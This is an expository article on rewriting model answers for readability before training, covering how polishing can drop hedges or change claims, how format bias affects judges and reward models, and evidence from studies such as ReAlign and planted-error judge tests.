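# Rewriting Model Answers for Readability Before Training: Effects on Content, Style and Evaluation

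## How rewriting for readability fits into model training

Rewriting for readability is a step in preparing the data from which a language model learns to answer questions. A developer takes a collection of prompts and original answers and has a language model, the rewriter, make each answer clearer or better laid out. The developer then trains a model on the rewritten versions, called polished answers. A polished answer may have shorter sentences, a warmer tone, headings, lists or bold type, and its meaning may differ slightly from the original's.

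Rewriting for readability is part of post-training, the stage that turns a model that can continue text into an assistant that answers requests.

### Training on answers and on preferences

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Software splits each answer into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), and training adjusts the model so that each token becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training minimises

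$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. The formula gives every token the same weight. The asterisks that make a word bold count for as much as the word "unless", so a model fine-tuned on polished answers learns their layout and their claims together. The method is in current use: Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, describe two Japanese models fine-tuned this way on about 10.8 billion tokens.

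Other methods learn from comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs directly. It measures the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, against a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any answer $y$, the quantity

$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

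is the answer's gain in log-probability since training began. DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from the differences between the two answers. If the chosen answers in thousands of pairs have bullet points and the rejected ones do not, the model will probably use bullet points more often, even if the answers were chosen for other reasons.

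A reward model gives an answer a numerical score that stands in for human preference. Developers train it on preference pairs too, usually with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. In this model, the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the score. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

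An automated judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two, so it needs no special training. Developers use judges to compare finished models and report the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answers. They also use judges to make training data. Liu and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt from their fine-tuned model and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer, labeled as chosen, with the lowest-scoring, labeled as rejected, if the top score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the lowest. They discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning that longer is better. Their selection rules include no similar check for headings,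 lists or bold type.

### From an original answer to a polished one

The rewriter receives both the prompt and the original answer, because a poem and a set of installation steps need different formats. Some pipelines let it leave a good answer unchanged. In *Textual Aesthetics in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the rewriter first judged, yes or no, whether the answer needed revising.

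Some rewriting prompts allow much more change than others. The main one in *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) is strict, allowing new wording but requiring the same final answer and exactly the same format. This rule is easy to enforce when the final answer is a letter in a multiple-choice test. It protects much less of the content in a paragraph of advice, where the qualifications may matter as much as the recommendation.

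Looser forms of rewriting change the content on purpose. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b regenerate an older collection of machine-written questions and answers because some questions were unclear and some answers incomplete. The model reworded the questions and wrote new answers, with intermediate calculations for mathematics and runnable code for programming. A comparison of the old and new answers would therefore show many differences that nobody regards as faults. For a set of safety-related prompts, the team was more careful, keeping the original final answers and only adding reasoning before them.

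Bukhari, Khalid and Aamir (2026), in *System X*, describe in unusual detail a pipeline between these extremes. They used a larger model, Qwen3-14B, to rewrite the replies on which they trained a small customer-support model. They told it to keep the intent and the main step in one or two sentences of plain text, at most 40 words long, without greetings, apologies or lists. They also told it not to add numbers, web addresses or policies that weren't in the customer's record or the original reply. Here, making replies more readable meant using less formatting.

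A program then dropped any rewrite that was empty, ran past two sentences or 55 words, still contained an unfilled template slot, or included an identifier found in neither the record nor the original reply. These checks removed 244 of 2,500 rows, or 9.8%. Most removals came from defects in the source, such as a customer message with a blank where an order number belonged. The checks would not catch a missing condition or an invented claim that contains no identifier. The rewriter did invent such claims in a pilot on messages written by human agents, where it added unsupported details such as a membership extension "for a month". Bukhari and colleagues left the human-written messages unchanged.

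When a rewrite fails a check, the developer can drop the row, as happened here, or go back to the original answer, as in *Reformatted Alignment* (2024). Rewrites that pass become targets for supervised fine-tuning or the chosen answers in preference pairs. If the rejected answer in a preference pair is the original, the pair differs only in what the rewriter changed, whereas a different, weaker answer mixes those changes with ordinary differences in quality.

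### Why developers rewrite

One reason to rewrite answers is cost. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that large, high-quality collections of human preferences are expensive. Good answers written by people are also expensive, and a rewriter lets a developer reuse existing answers instead.

Training data also tends to come from many sources. The fine-tuning set for LLM-jp-4 has 21 parts, some written by people and some by various older models, and the parts differ in length and layout. Unless the answers are edited into a common style, the model learns all of these styles. Rewriting can remove obvious defects too. The replies in the first version of System X still contained template slots, which later versions of the model had to unlearn or avoid.

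The most direct reason to rewrite answers is to help the people who read them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives user experience as the main reason for rewriting reasoning that people found hard to follow. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) tests rewriting as a way to make physicians' answers easier for patients. *LLUMI* (2026) uses a model to make Reddit users' comments to people in distress more supportive while keeping their intent. When the answer will appear in a chat window, the rewriter usually works in Markdown, which uses typed symbols to produce headings, lists and bold type. According to *FMBench* (2026), Markdown has become the common format for chat assistants because people can read it as it stands and different programs display it consistently.

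### An invented example

The following example is invented. A user asks how to stop a program from crashing, and the original answer is a plain paragraph:

> Deleting the cache folder should fix the crash if you close the program first. On the shared lab machines, though, I'd leave the folder alone, because it also holds other people's settings.

It contains a hedge ("should"), a condition ("as long as you close the program first") and an exception (the shared lab machines). A rewriter returns this:

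> Deleting the cache folder after closing the program fixes the crash. On shared lab machines, the folder should be left alone because it also holds other people's settings.

| Change | Kind |
|---|---|
| A heading, three bullets and bold type | Layout |
| Closing the program comes before deleting the folder | Layout; the condition survives as a step |
| A bold label replaces "though" before the exception | Layout; the exception survives |
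| "should fix" becomes "fixes" | Content; the hedge is gone |

Much of this is an improvement. The steps are now in the order the user has to follow, and someone on a lab machine can find the relevant line quickly. But the polished answer presents the remedy as certain, when it was only likely in the original, so a user whose program still crashes has been told something false.

Layout and content are less separate than they appear in the table. People tend to read a short paragraph to the end before they act, but with a list of steps they tend to act on each line as they reach it. A user in the lab might delete the folder before reading the third bullet. The new layout could therefore lead to a mistake even though no claim has changed.

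### Three questions to keep apart

Content drift is a change in what an answer claims, qualifies or leaves out, such as the lost "should". We can check whether a rewriter causes it, without training a model, by comparing each original answer with its polished version claim by claim and noting every hedge, condition or exception that has changed or disappeared and every statement that is new. *LLUMI* reports a quicker comparison, in which the revised comments stayed close in meaning to the originals and rarely contradicted them. This is good evidence against wholesale rewriting of what people said, but weaker evidence about small omissions. The polished answer about the cache folder, for example, lost its "should" but is still close in meaning to the original and barely contradicts it.

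Rewriting can change an answer's tone a lot without changing its facts, so tone needs to be checked separately. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* found that rewriting physicians' answers made them easier to read. In one collection, rewriting with the model Mixtral also raised the share of answers with a caring tone from 33.3% to 92%.

Style drift is a change in the form of a trained model's answers, meaning their length, lists, headings or tone. Some style drift is usually intended. It is harder to tell whether training on polished answers also changes anything else, such as accuracy, willingness to express doubt or how well the model follows instructions. To find out, a developer needs a control arm, which is a second training run with the same starting model, prompts and settings but the original answers. If the two models differ in how often they are right or how often they hedge, the rewriting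 changed more than layout. If they differ only in form, the next step is to check where that form appears. Developers complain of bullet points in reply to casual questions and headings nobody requested, habits that *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces to Markdown in training data. It argues that the same habits persist in plain prose as stock transitions and frequent em dashes. If so, counting only headings and bullets would understate the drift.

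Bukhari and colleagues say they ran no matched comparison without rewriting for System X, so its results can't isolate the effect of rewriting. An earlier version, trained on many short, templated support replies, scored 45.0% on IFEval, a test of whether models follow explicit instructions, compared with 55.5% for the untouched starting model. A later version of the same size, trained on rewritten replies, scored 49.5%. The rewriting may have helped, but the later version also had a different balance of training data, and the difference between the two versions could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

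Format bias is an evaluator's tendency to score one layout higher than another when the content is the same. A judge, reward model or human reader can have this bias even if no training data has been rewritten. Researchers can test for it by giving the evaluator two versions that differ only in layout, in both orders if it compares them side by side. In the invented example, "should" would first have to be restored to the bulleted version. Otherwise, a judge that preferred the list might be responding to its more confident wording rather than its layout.

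A higher judge score after training on polished answers does not show why the score rose. The rewriter may have added useful content, the model may have learned to answer better, or the judge may have given higher marks for the layout. In System X, the judge Gemma 4 rated 20.0% of the earlier version's replies and 38.0% of the later version's as fit to send. Average marks out of 5 rose from 2.40 to 2.93 for helpfulness and from 4.33 to 4.65 for clean form, while marks for sticking to the facts in the customer's record barely changed, from 4.40 to 4.35. These figures are consistent with a real gain in usefulness, but also with a judge whose helpfulness marks depend partly on tidy form.

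The problem is worse when the judge also helps build the training data. For LLM-jp-4, gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the fine-tuning answers, filtered them for quality, and later scored the candidates for the preference pairs. Any format bias in gpt-oss-120b would influence LLM-jp-4 at each step, and a final evaluation by the same judge, or one with a similar bias, would then score the result as an improvement.

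## What polishing changes in a text, and whether automatic checks notice

People also change their own texts when they revise them, so a comparison of texts before and after rewriting needs a human baseline. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 argumentative essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so each essay has one human revision and several by models.

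### Student essays revised by people and by models

The models received five instructions: revise the essay, make "minimal" edits, edit the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, and expand it. To measure how much each revision changed an essay, the team used sentence embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar subjects and wording. The team reduced each list to the two numbers that best captured the differences among the essays, then plotted every essay before and after revision. The shifts between these points have no natural unit, so they can only be compared with one another.

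With the expert's comments included, the minimal instruction produced a shift of 0.225 for Claude, 0.312 for Gemini and 0.294 for GPT-5 mini. The instruction to expand the essay produced shifts of 0.199, 0.354 and 0.383, so minimal editing moved the essays about as far as adding new material did. The wording of the prompt probably explains this, because the instruction Abdulhai and colleagues call a minimal edit was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". The result is therefore weak evidence about light copyediting. It is more relevant to rewriting for readability, where the developer also asks for a new version of an existing text.

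Grammar edits shifted the essays much less, by 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. With a second embedding model, the shifts were between 0.010 and 0.013 when the models saw only the draft, and about three times as large (0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini) when the models also saw the expert's comments. Those comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with an instruction to fix the grammar. A rewriter that receives only an answer and a request to tidy it is closer to the draft-only case, where the shifts were small.

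The students' revisions moved their essays less than the models' revisions did, and in many different directions. The models moved the essays in a common direction, into a region of the plot where no student's essay lay. They also replaced far more of the vocabulary. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies grow further apart. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the models' averages under the minimal instruction, with comments, ranged from 0.570 to 0.616.

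One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In a grammar edit, Claude changed this to say that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The student's sentence had no grammatical error. Dropping "perhaps" made the claim firmer, and the added condition turned a doubt about the cars into a question of timing.

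In a general revision of another passage, GPT-5 mini made a different kind of change by replacing the student's four objections to the cars with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The objections had included lost profits in other industries and situations that the technology could not handle. The revision kept the student's conclusion that the benefits outweigh the risks, so a check of the conclusion alone would have missed the change.

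### What embedding distance can and cannot show

The argument that meaning changed depends largely on these examples, because the distances alone can't establish it. An embedding mixes subject, vocabulary and tone in one set of numbers. Under the minimal instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Changes as large as the models' could move an essay's embedding even if every claim survived. Abdulhai and colleagues read the common direction of movement as a drift towards support for self-driving cars, but it could also come from a style the three models share.

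A small embedding distance doesn't guarantee that an edit preserved the meaning either. Grammar edits moved the essays far less than minimal edits did, but it was a grammar edit that removed the "perhaps". One embedding represents hundreds of words, so a single hedge has very little effect on it.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for content. Across three studies with more than 880,000 texts, it found that models keep the core content when they polish and rewrite, but that variation in the complexity of the writing shrinks by 21% to 50%. This is compatible with the essay results if "core content" means the main message, which the passage that lost its four objections still kept. A person who wants to sound like themselves has reason to mind the loss of variety, but a developer may want a uniform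 style.

### How often hedges change

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how paraphrasing changes the certainty a sentence expresses, a kind of change that embeddings handle badly. They had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. The team showed it each pair without labels, in both orders, and counted the pair as unchanged if it picked a different version each time.

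On 240 pairs rated by 129 people, the judge's ratings matched the average human rating better than a typical person's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 versus 0.34. The people agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the degree of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24.3% to 38.3% of the radiology sentences. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often in the scientific sentences and mostly lowered it in the radiology ones. When the models rewrote the findings as news, certainty changed in up to 75.3% of the sentences. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of news sentences that people had written about the same findings, though those writers had other goals and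 more context.

One result shows that rewriting in plain language doesn't have to remove more hedges than other rewording does. Four of the five models altered certainty less often when they simplified the radiology sentences for patients than when they paraphrased them. Qwen3-8B did so 18.2% of the time when simplifying and 31.1% when paraphrasing.

Newer and larger models still change how certain a text sounds. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 altered certainty in 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%). Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases, but on the scientific sentences most of the change came in the first round. A developer who rewrites answers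 that another model has already rewritten could therefore add to earlier changes in certainty.

Belem and colleagues also tested instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. Together, the three instructions reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across the models. Unlike the other two, the instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases in certainty. That balance has some value for training data, because errors in both directions don't consistently push the trained model towards confidence.

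*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) contains a more specific polishing prompt. The rewriter receives an answer with a confidence level attached to each sentence, along with phrases suited to each level, and must make the prose fluent while keeping every confidence level and factual claim. It therefore doesn't have to infer each sentence's confidence level.

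Hedges have also become rarer in machine-learning abstracts. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into wide use, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive verbs such as "demonstrate" stayed almost level. Researchers' habits may have changed for reasons other than language models.

Nnamdi and colleagues (2026) treat "epistemic erosion" as a class of error distinct from hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, cites their work as evidence that model summaries and rewrites can shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text. The distinction is useful in practice because a hallucination check looks for statements the source doesn't support, and one tuned to catch invented names and numbers could miss a deleted "may".

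### Side effects of a rewriting request

When a developer asks a model to change one feature of a text, others can change too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested how precisely models follow rewriting requests. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. For each of 64 texts from news, social media, novels and screen synopses, they made 32 requests. Each request named three features to change, by small or large amounts, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same.

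Let $z_0$ be the position of the original text, $z^*$ the position requested and $\hat z$ the position of the rewrite. The researchers split the actual movement, $\hat z - z_0$, into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. Their measure of side effects is the size of the second part as a share of the whole movement:

$$\frac{\lVert (\hat z - z_0)_\perp \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}.$$

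The sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change measures how far a rewrite strays from the requested direction. It is 0 when the two changes point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718, or an angle of about 46 degrees. Some of this deviation comes from changing the three requested features in the wrong proportions, and the rest from changing the feature that should have stayed the same.

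When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to change reading difficulty without mentioning formality, it also made the harder texts more formal. Difficulty and formality often go together in ordinary writing, but the difficulty formula uses the length of sentences and words while the formality formula uses parts of speech, so either score can change without the other. Because of this association, a rewriter asked for easier prose might also make it more casual. Similarly, GPT-4o has corrected typos when asked to change a different feature of the text.

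Telling the model to change nothing else did not fix the side effects. Generating many versions and keeping the closest helped, but required much more generation. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality. Its average total error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but the side-effect measure rose from 0.147 to 0.160. Before that training, the model returned the text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests, which produces no side effects but also no improvement.

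All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The formulas measure form, so the study doesn't show whether any claims changed. But it is relevant to style drift. If a rewriter makes answers more casual or formal whenever it makes them easier to read, the trained model may learn both changes, and the developer may have measured only readability.

### Whether a judge notices a changed claim

A developer who expects polishing to change the meaning of some answers can have a second model compare each polished answer with the original and reject those that changed. Kaliutau tested this kind of check by planting one small error in each of 80 short passages. Of these errors, 40 altered a claim's modality, as from "may" to "will", 29 altered a frequency or quantity, as from "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 altered precision, as from "roughly" to "exactly". Gemma 4 31B then reworded the rest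 of each passage and kept the altered sentence word for word.

Four judges compared the original passage with the altered one and assessed whether the meaning had been preserved. The alteration was either the only change or part of a broader rewrite. In a third condition, the judges saw the same rewrites but also had a checklist that required them to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, and to reject any change in certainty even if the general message matched. The correct verdict was always rejection. The table shows how often each judge approved instead.

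| Judge | Altered sentence only | Inside a rewrite | Inside a rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Judges missed more changes inside a rewrite than when the same changes appeared on their own. Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewriting raised the false approval rate by 23.3 percentage points for GLM and 60.0 for DeepSeek, with the other two judges in between. No judge caught a change inside a rewrite in these passages after missing it on its own. The checklist lowered the false approval rate by 24.0 to 76.0 points.

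The judges also received two easy cases each time: the original with a heading added, and a flat denial of it. They approved 909 of the 924 texts with an added heading and rejected every denial. A developer who tested a judge only on cases like these would have concluded that it worked.

The judge sometimes detected a planted error but still approved the rewrite. In one passage, the error changed the claim that we "often" mistake familiarity for understanding to "always". DeepSeek rejected this change when it was the only edit, but approved the rewrite that contained it, with the explanation that the change was minor and "does not alter overall meaning". With the checklist, DeepSeek rejected the same rewrite and identified the change in frequency. In 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals, the explanation contained both the old and the new word, which suggests that the instruction left too much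 room to decide what counts as meaning. Gemma's explanations never contained both words, so Gemma may have missed many of the changes.

The study used only one rewriter, Gemma, which was also the most lenient judge. A preference for its own prose can't fully explain this leniency, since Gemma also approved 45% of the altered passages that no model had rewritten. A single person or assistant picked clear changes to plant, so the approval rates don't measure how many errors go undetected in ordinary use. Of 960 planned judgments, 36 were missing. Only three of the eight comparisons met Kaliutau's preset standards for completeness and controls, although no way of filling in the missing judgments would reverse any of the eight effects.

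Most of the rewrites also contained errors other than the planted one. A review of 24 of them, conducted without seeing the verdicts, found another possible change in 20. In one, a tentative inference about the structure of the universe had become a definite claim. The comparison therefore measures the effect of everything the rewriter did, including its other mistakes. A judge using the checklist may sometimes have rejected a rewrite because of one of those mistakes. The approvals were still errors, because the approved rewrites contained the planted error.

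That count of 20 in 24 is informative by itself because Gemma had instructions to keep every claim and qualification. It probably overstates the effect of ordinary polishing, because the passages contained many qualifiers by design and Gemma had to reword every sentence but one.

It is still unknown how often the checklist leads judges to reject faithful rewrites, because Kaliutau included no faithful full-length paraphrases. The checklist may make judges too strict, since GLM approved 69 of 77 harmless headings with it and 74 of 78 without it. Unnecessary rejections do little damage if the developer uses the original answer instead. If the developer drops the row, a strict judge could remove many of the answers that contain qualifications, because they give the judge the most grounds for rejection.

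### Comparing the checks

The passage about familiarity and understanding is 48 words long. Changing "often" to "always" keeps the length the same and alters about 2% of the words, so neither a length check nor an edit-rate check would flag it. In the full rewrite, Gemma made this change, kept the rest of the sentence, and reworded the passage's other sentence, which is 30 words long. An edit-rate check would probably flag this version, but it would be just as likely to flag a faithful paraphrase.

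| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length ratio (polished length divided by original length) | Truncated answers and long additions | Any substitution of similar length |
| Edit rate (share of words changed) | Wholesale rewriting where the developer wanted a light edit | A single changed qualifier; whether a large edit was faithful |
| Embedding similarity | A change of subject and perhaps large omissions | Hedges, exceptions and exact numbers; whether style or content moved |
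| Judge approval | Open contradictions | Small changes of certainty or scope inside a fluent rewrite |
| Claim-by-claim checklist | Most changes of certainty, frequency and precision in Kaliutau's test | Changes the judge still overlooks; how many good rewrites it rejects |
| Planted errors | A judge or prompt that is too lenient | Kinds of error nobody planted; how often the rewriter makes errors |

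Length checks take little enough compute to run on every rewrite, and both Jiang and colleagues' pipeline and System X included one. These checks are best at finding mechanical failures. The filters in *Reformatted Alignment* also work on individual rewrites, and any such filter can miss a fluent error. Combining length, edit rate and embedding similarity doesn't help much in detecting lost hedges, because all three respond mainly to how much of the text has changed.

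Some researchers have used small trained models to score a text's certainty. Belem and colleagues found that these models gave uniformly high scores, which made it hard to distinguish moderately certain sentences from very certain ones. The models also scored each text separately. Showing a judge both versions side by side worked better, and a developer who has kept the original answers can do this easily.

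A claim-by-claim check can also record what kind of change occurred. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical summaries and plain-language revisions, first tests whether a finding is still present in the new text, then measures increased certainty and added hedging separately. A single similarity score would combine all three. The distinction matters for training data because a strengthened claim may teach the model something false, while a missing one makes the answer less complete.

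Matching claims is harder in longer texts, where a rewriter can merge two sentences or move an exception into another paragraph. Belem and colleagues extended their method to full documents by having the judge first find the counterpart of each claim. They tested this step on controlled rewrites but not against human readers, and they call the results initial evidence.

Planted errors test the checker, so they are useful before a developer relies on any other method. Kaliutau recommends them for this purpose, along with harmless examples similar to the rewrites the system should accept. A developer could alter a hundred answers from its own collection, run them through its rewriter and count how many altered claims the checker accepts. The developer would still have to compare a random sample of real rewrites with their originals to learn how often the rewriter makes such changes unprompted.

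### From essays and scientific passages to model answers

Rewriting would probably shift model-written answers less than it shifted the student essays. Those essays were personal and opinionated, and the models made them more impersonal. Model-written answers are likely to be closer to that style already. But if an answer advises against something with a "perhaps", a rewriter could still change its conclusion, as happened with the student's sentence.

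Kaliutau's passages are closer to model answers than their subject matter suggests, because they are labelled with 17 source models and so appear to be machine-written. But they are short explanations without the lists, code and step-by-step instructions common in chat. The finding about judges should transfer better than any rate of drift, because it concerns the comparison of two texts. Its weakness is that all four judges are small or inexpensive models by the standards of late 2026. A stronger judge might need less help from a checklist, but it would cost more to run on every answer in a large training set.

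How much a rewriter can inflate certainty depends largely on how often the original answers hedge. Belem and colleagues found 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words in the radiology sentences and 1.54 in the scientific ones. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences. Answers about medicine, law or an unexplained software fault have more hedges to lose than answers to easy questions, so a random sample dominated by easy questions could make a rewriter look safer than it is.

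A radiologist writes "possibly" because the image leaves room for doubt, but a model may hedge out of habit, writing "it may be helpful to consider" before sound advice. Removing that phrase shortens the answer without making it less accurate. Every check in the table measures the rewrite against the original answer, so a strict checklist could count this improvement as an error. To distinguish habitual hedges from real doubt, a developer needs evidence about whether the original claim was true or how confident the model was in it.

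## Fine-tuning on rewritten answers

Researchers have to train a model on rewritten answers to find out what it learns from them, because comparing the answers with the originals only shows what the rewriter changed. The early evidence for rewriting comes from *Reformatted Alignment*, which fine-tuned the same models on original and on rewritten answers and found that the rewritten ones led to large gains in school mathematics. The paper attributes these gains to format, but the evidence only partly supports that explanation.

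### How ReAlign rewrites a training set

The method, ReAlign, sorts prompts into 46 task types, such as email writing, code correction and maths puzzles, and gives each type its own format. The team drew several candidate formats from sample answers by GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, and four people who hadn't designed the formats picked their favourites. The maths format is a short analysis, a list of solution steps, a second list explaining them, and then the result and a conclusion.

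In *Reformatted Alignment*, a small trained model assigns each prompt to a type, and it chose correctly for 78.3% of test questions. The rewriter, GPT-3.5, then receives the prompt, the original answer and the format for that type. Its instructions are to copy the original answer if the format doesn't suit the request, and otherwise to change only the format, keeping the meaning and information the same. The pipeline doesn't rewrite answers for some types, including stories, poems and personal advice.

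For five types that depend on facts, such as open questions and fact checking, the rewriter also receives up to five Google search results. In one published example, the question is whether it is true that a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors, and the original answer is "True." The rewritten answer is a paragraph with a recommendation of a particular Roomba for hard floors and a warning that robot vacuums may lack the power to deep-clean carpets. Readers may well prefer the rewritten answer, but most of its content was not in the original.

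The pipeline restores the original answer if the rewrite is less than half as long, adds or loses code, or drops the correct result of an exam question. No filter rejects a rewrite for being too long. The pipeline also favors length, since it generates two rewrites of each answer and keeps the longer one.

The team applied ReAlign to three general collections of answers and two maths collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). In the general collections, between 15.9% and 29.9% of answers had more than a fifth of their words changed. In the maths collections, the rewriter had to rewrite every answer. Rewriting the 7,500 answers in GSM8K took about an hour and a half and cost about $3.

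The team then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B on each version. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Model and training set | GSM8K test: original answers | GSM8K test: polished answers | MATH test: original answers | MATH test: polished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, trained on GSM8K | 46.77 | 56.63 | 5.02 | 5.46 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, trained on MATH | 14.48 | 25.17 | 6.14 | 7.14 |
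| Mistral-7B, trained on GSM8K | 61.25 | 68.16 | 10.64 | 12.70 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on MATH | 28.35 | 38.21 | 13.18 | 15.30 |

Polished answers did better in all eight comparisons. The GSM8K test has about 1,000 problems, so gains of 7 to 11 points are too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. Both models are old and small for late 2026, and current models would score much higher before fine-tuning. But the comparison includes a control arm, which many later accounts of rewriting lack.

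### Whether the format raised the maths scores

The rewriter in *Reformatted Alignment* must have written a good deal of new text for the maths problems, although the paper says the improvement came "merely by reformatting the response". The average GSM8K answer grew from 131 to 328 tokens, and the average MATH answer from 244 to 375. Putting existing sentences into lists can't more than double the length of an answer. The format required new text because the terse original solutions had no analysis or explanation to rearrange. The pipeline runs no searches for maths problems, so the added text didn't come from retrieved facts.

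The team had GPT-3.5 explain each original solution step by step, without the ReAlign format, to test whether length or extra explanation was responsible. It also tried two variants of the format on GSM8K, one that separated the calculations from the words and one that put special markers around each calculation.

| GSM8K training answers | Average tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
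| Original | 131 | 46.77 | 61.25 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 342 | 48.60 | 53.37 |
| ReAlign | 328 | 56.63 | 68.16 |
| ReAlign, calculations kept apart | not given | 55.57 | 62.09 |
| ReAlign, calculations in markers | not given | 57.01 | 63.61 |

This is good evidence against the objection about length. The explanations were slightly longer than the ReAlign answers, yet they raised LLaMA-2's score by less than 2 points and lowered Mistral's by almost 8. The MATH results are less clear, since the explanations did slightly better than ReAlign for LLaMA-2 (7.30% against 7.14%) and slightly worse for Mistral (13.94% against 15.30%).

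However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of layout, because the explanations and the ReAlign answers came from different prompts and contain different sentences. ReAlign's format also covers each problem twice, first as calculations and then as reasons. A test of layout alone would keep the wording of the ReAlign answers and remove only the headings and list marks. The evidence supports the narrower claim that GPT-3.5 rewrites in this format made better training data than the original solutions or GPT-3.5's plain explanations of them.

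The team also concludes that formats people find natural work best. Mistral's results support this, since both of the more awkward variants scored lower than the standard format. But with LLaMA-2, the version with markers scored 0.38 points higher than the standard format, a difference of about four problems in 1,000.

The scoring could also have contributed to the gain. A program took the last number in each response as the model's answer, and the ReAlign format always ends with the result. A model that solved a problem but then mentioned another number would be marked wrong. This probably explains little of the gain, because the original solutions quoted in the team's prompts also end with the final number.

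### Errors and habits in the rewritten data

The team compared 100 rewritten answers from Open-Platypus, a collection of mostly scientific and logical questions, with the originals. It judged 40 of the rewrites better, 40 about equal and 20 worse. Of the 20 worse rewrites, seven used the wrong format because the prompt had been misclassified, six ignored part of the user's request, five changed a correct answer and two were incomplete.

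Five in 100 is a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Even so, the rewriter sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones despite instructions to preserve the meaning, and most of the filters would not catch these errors. The count also leaves out subtler changes because the team asked which answer was better. A rewrite that lost a hedge but gained a clear structure could have counted as an improvement.

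Models trained on data with these errors still improved on average. However, they may have learned individual false claims that an average can obscure and that the maths tests would not detect.

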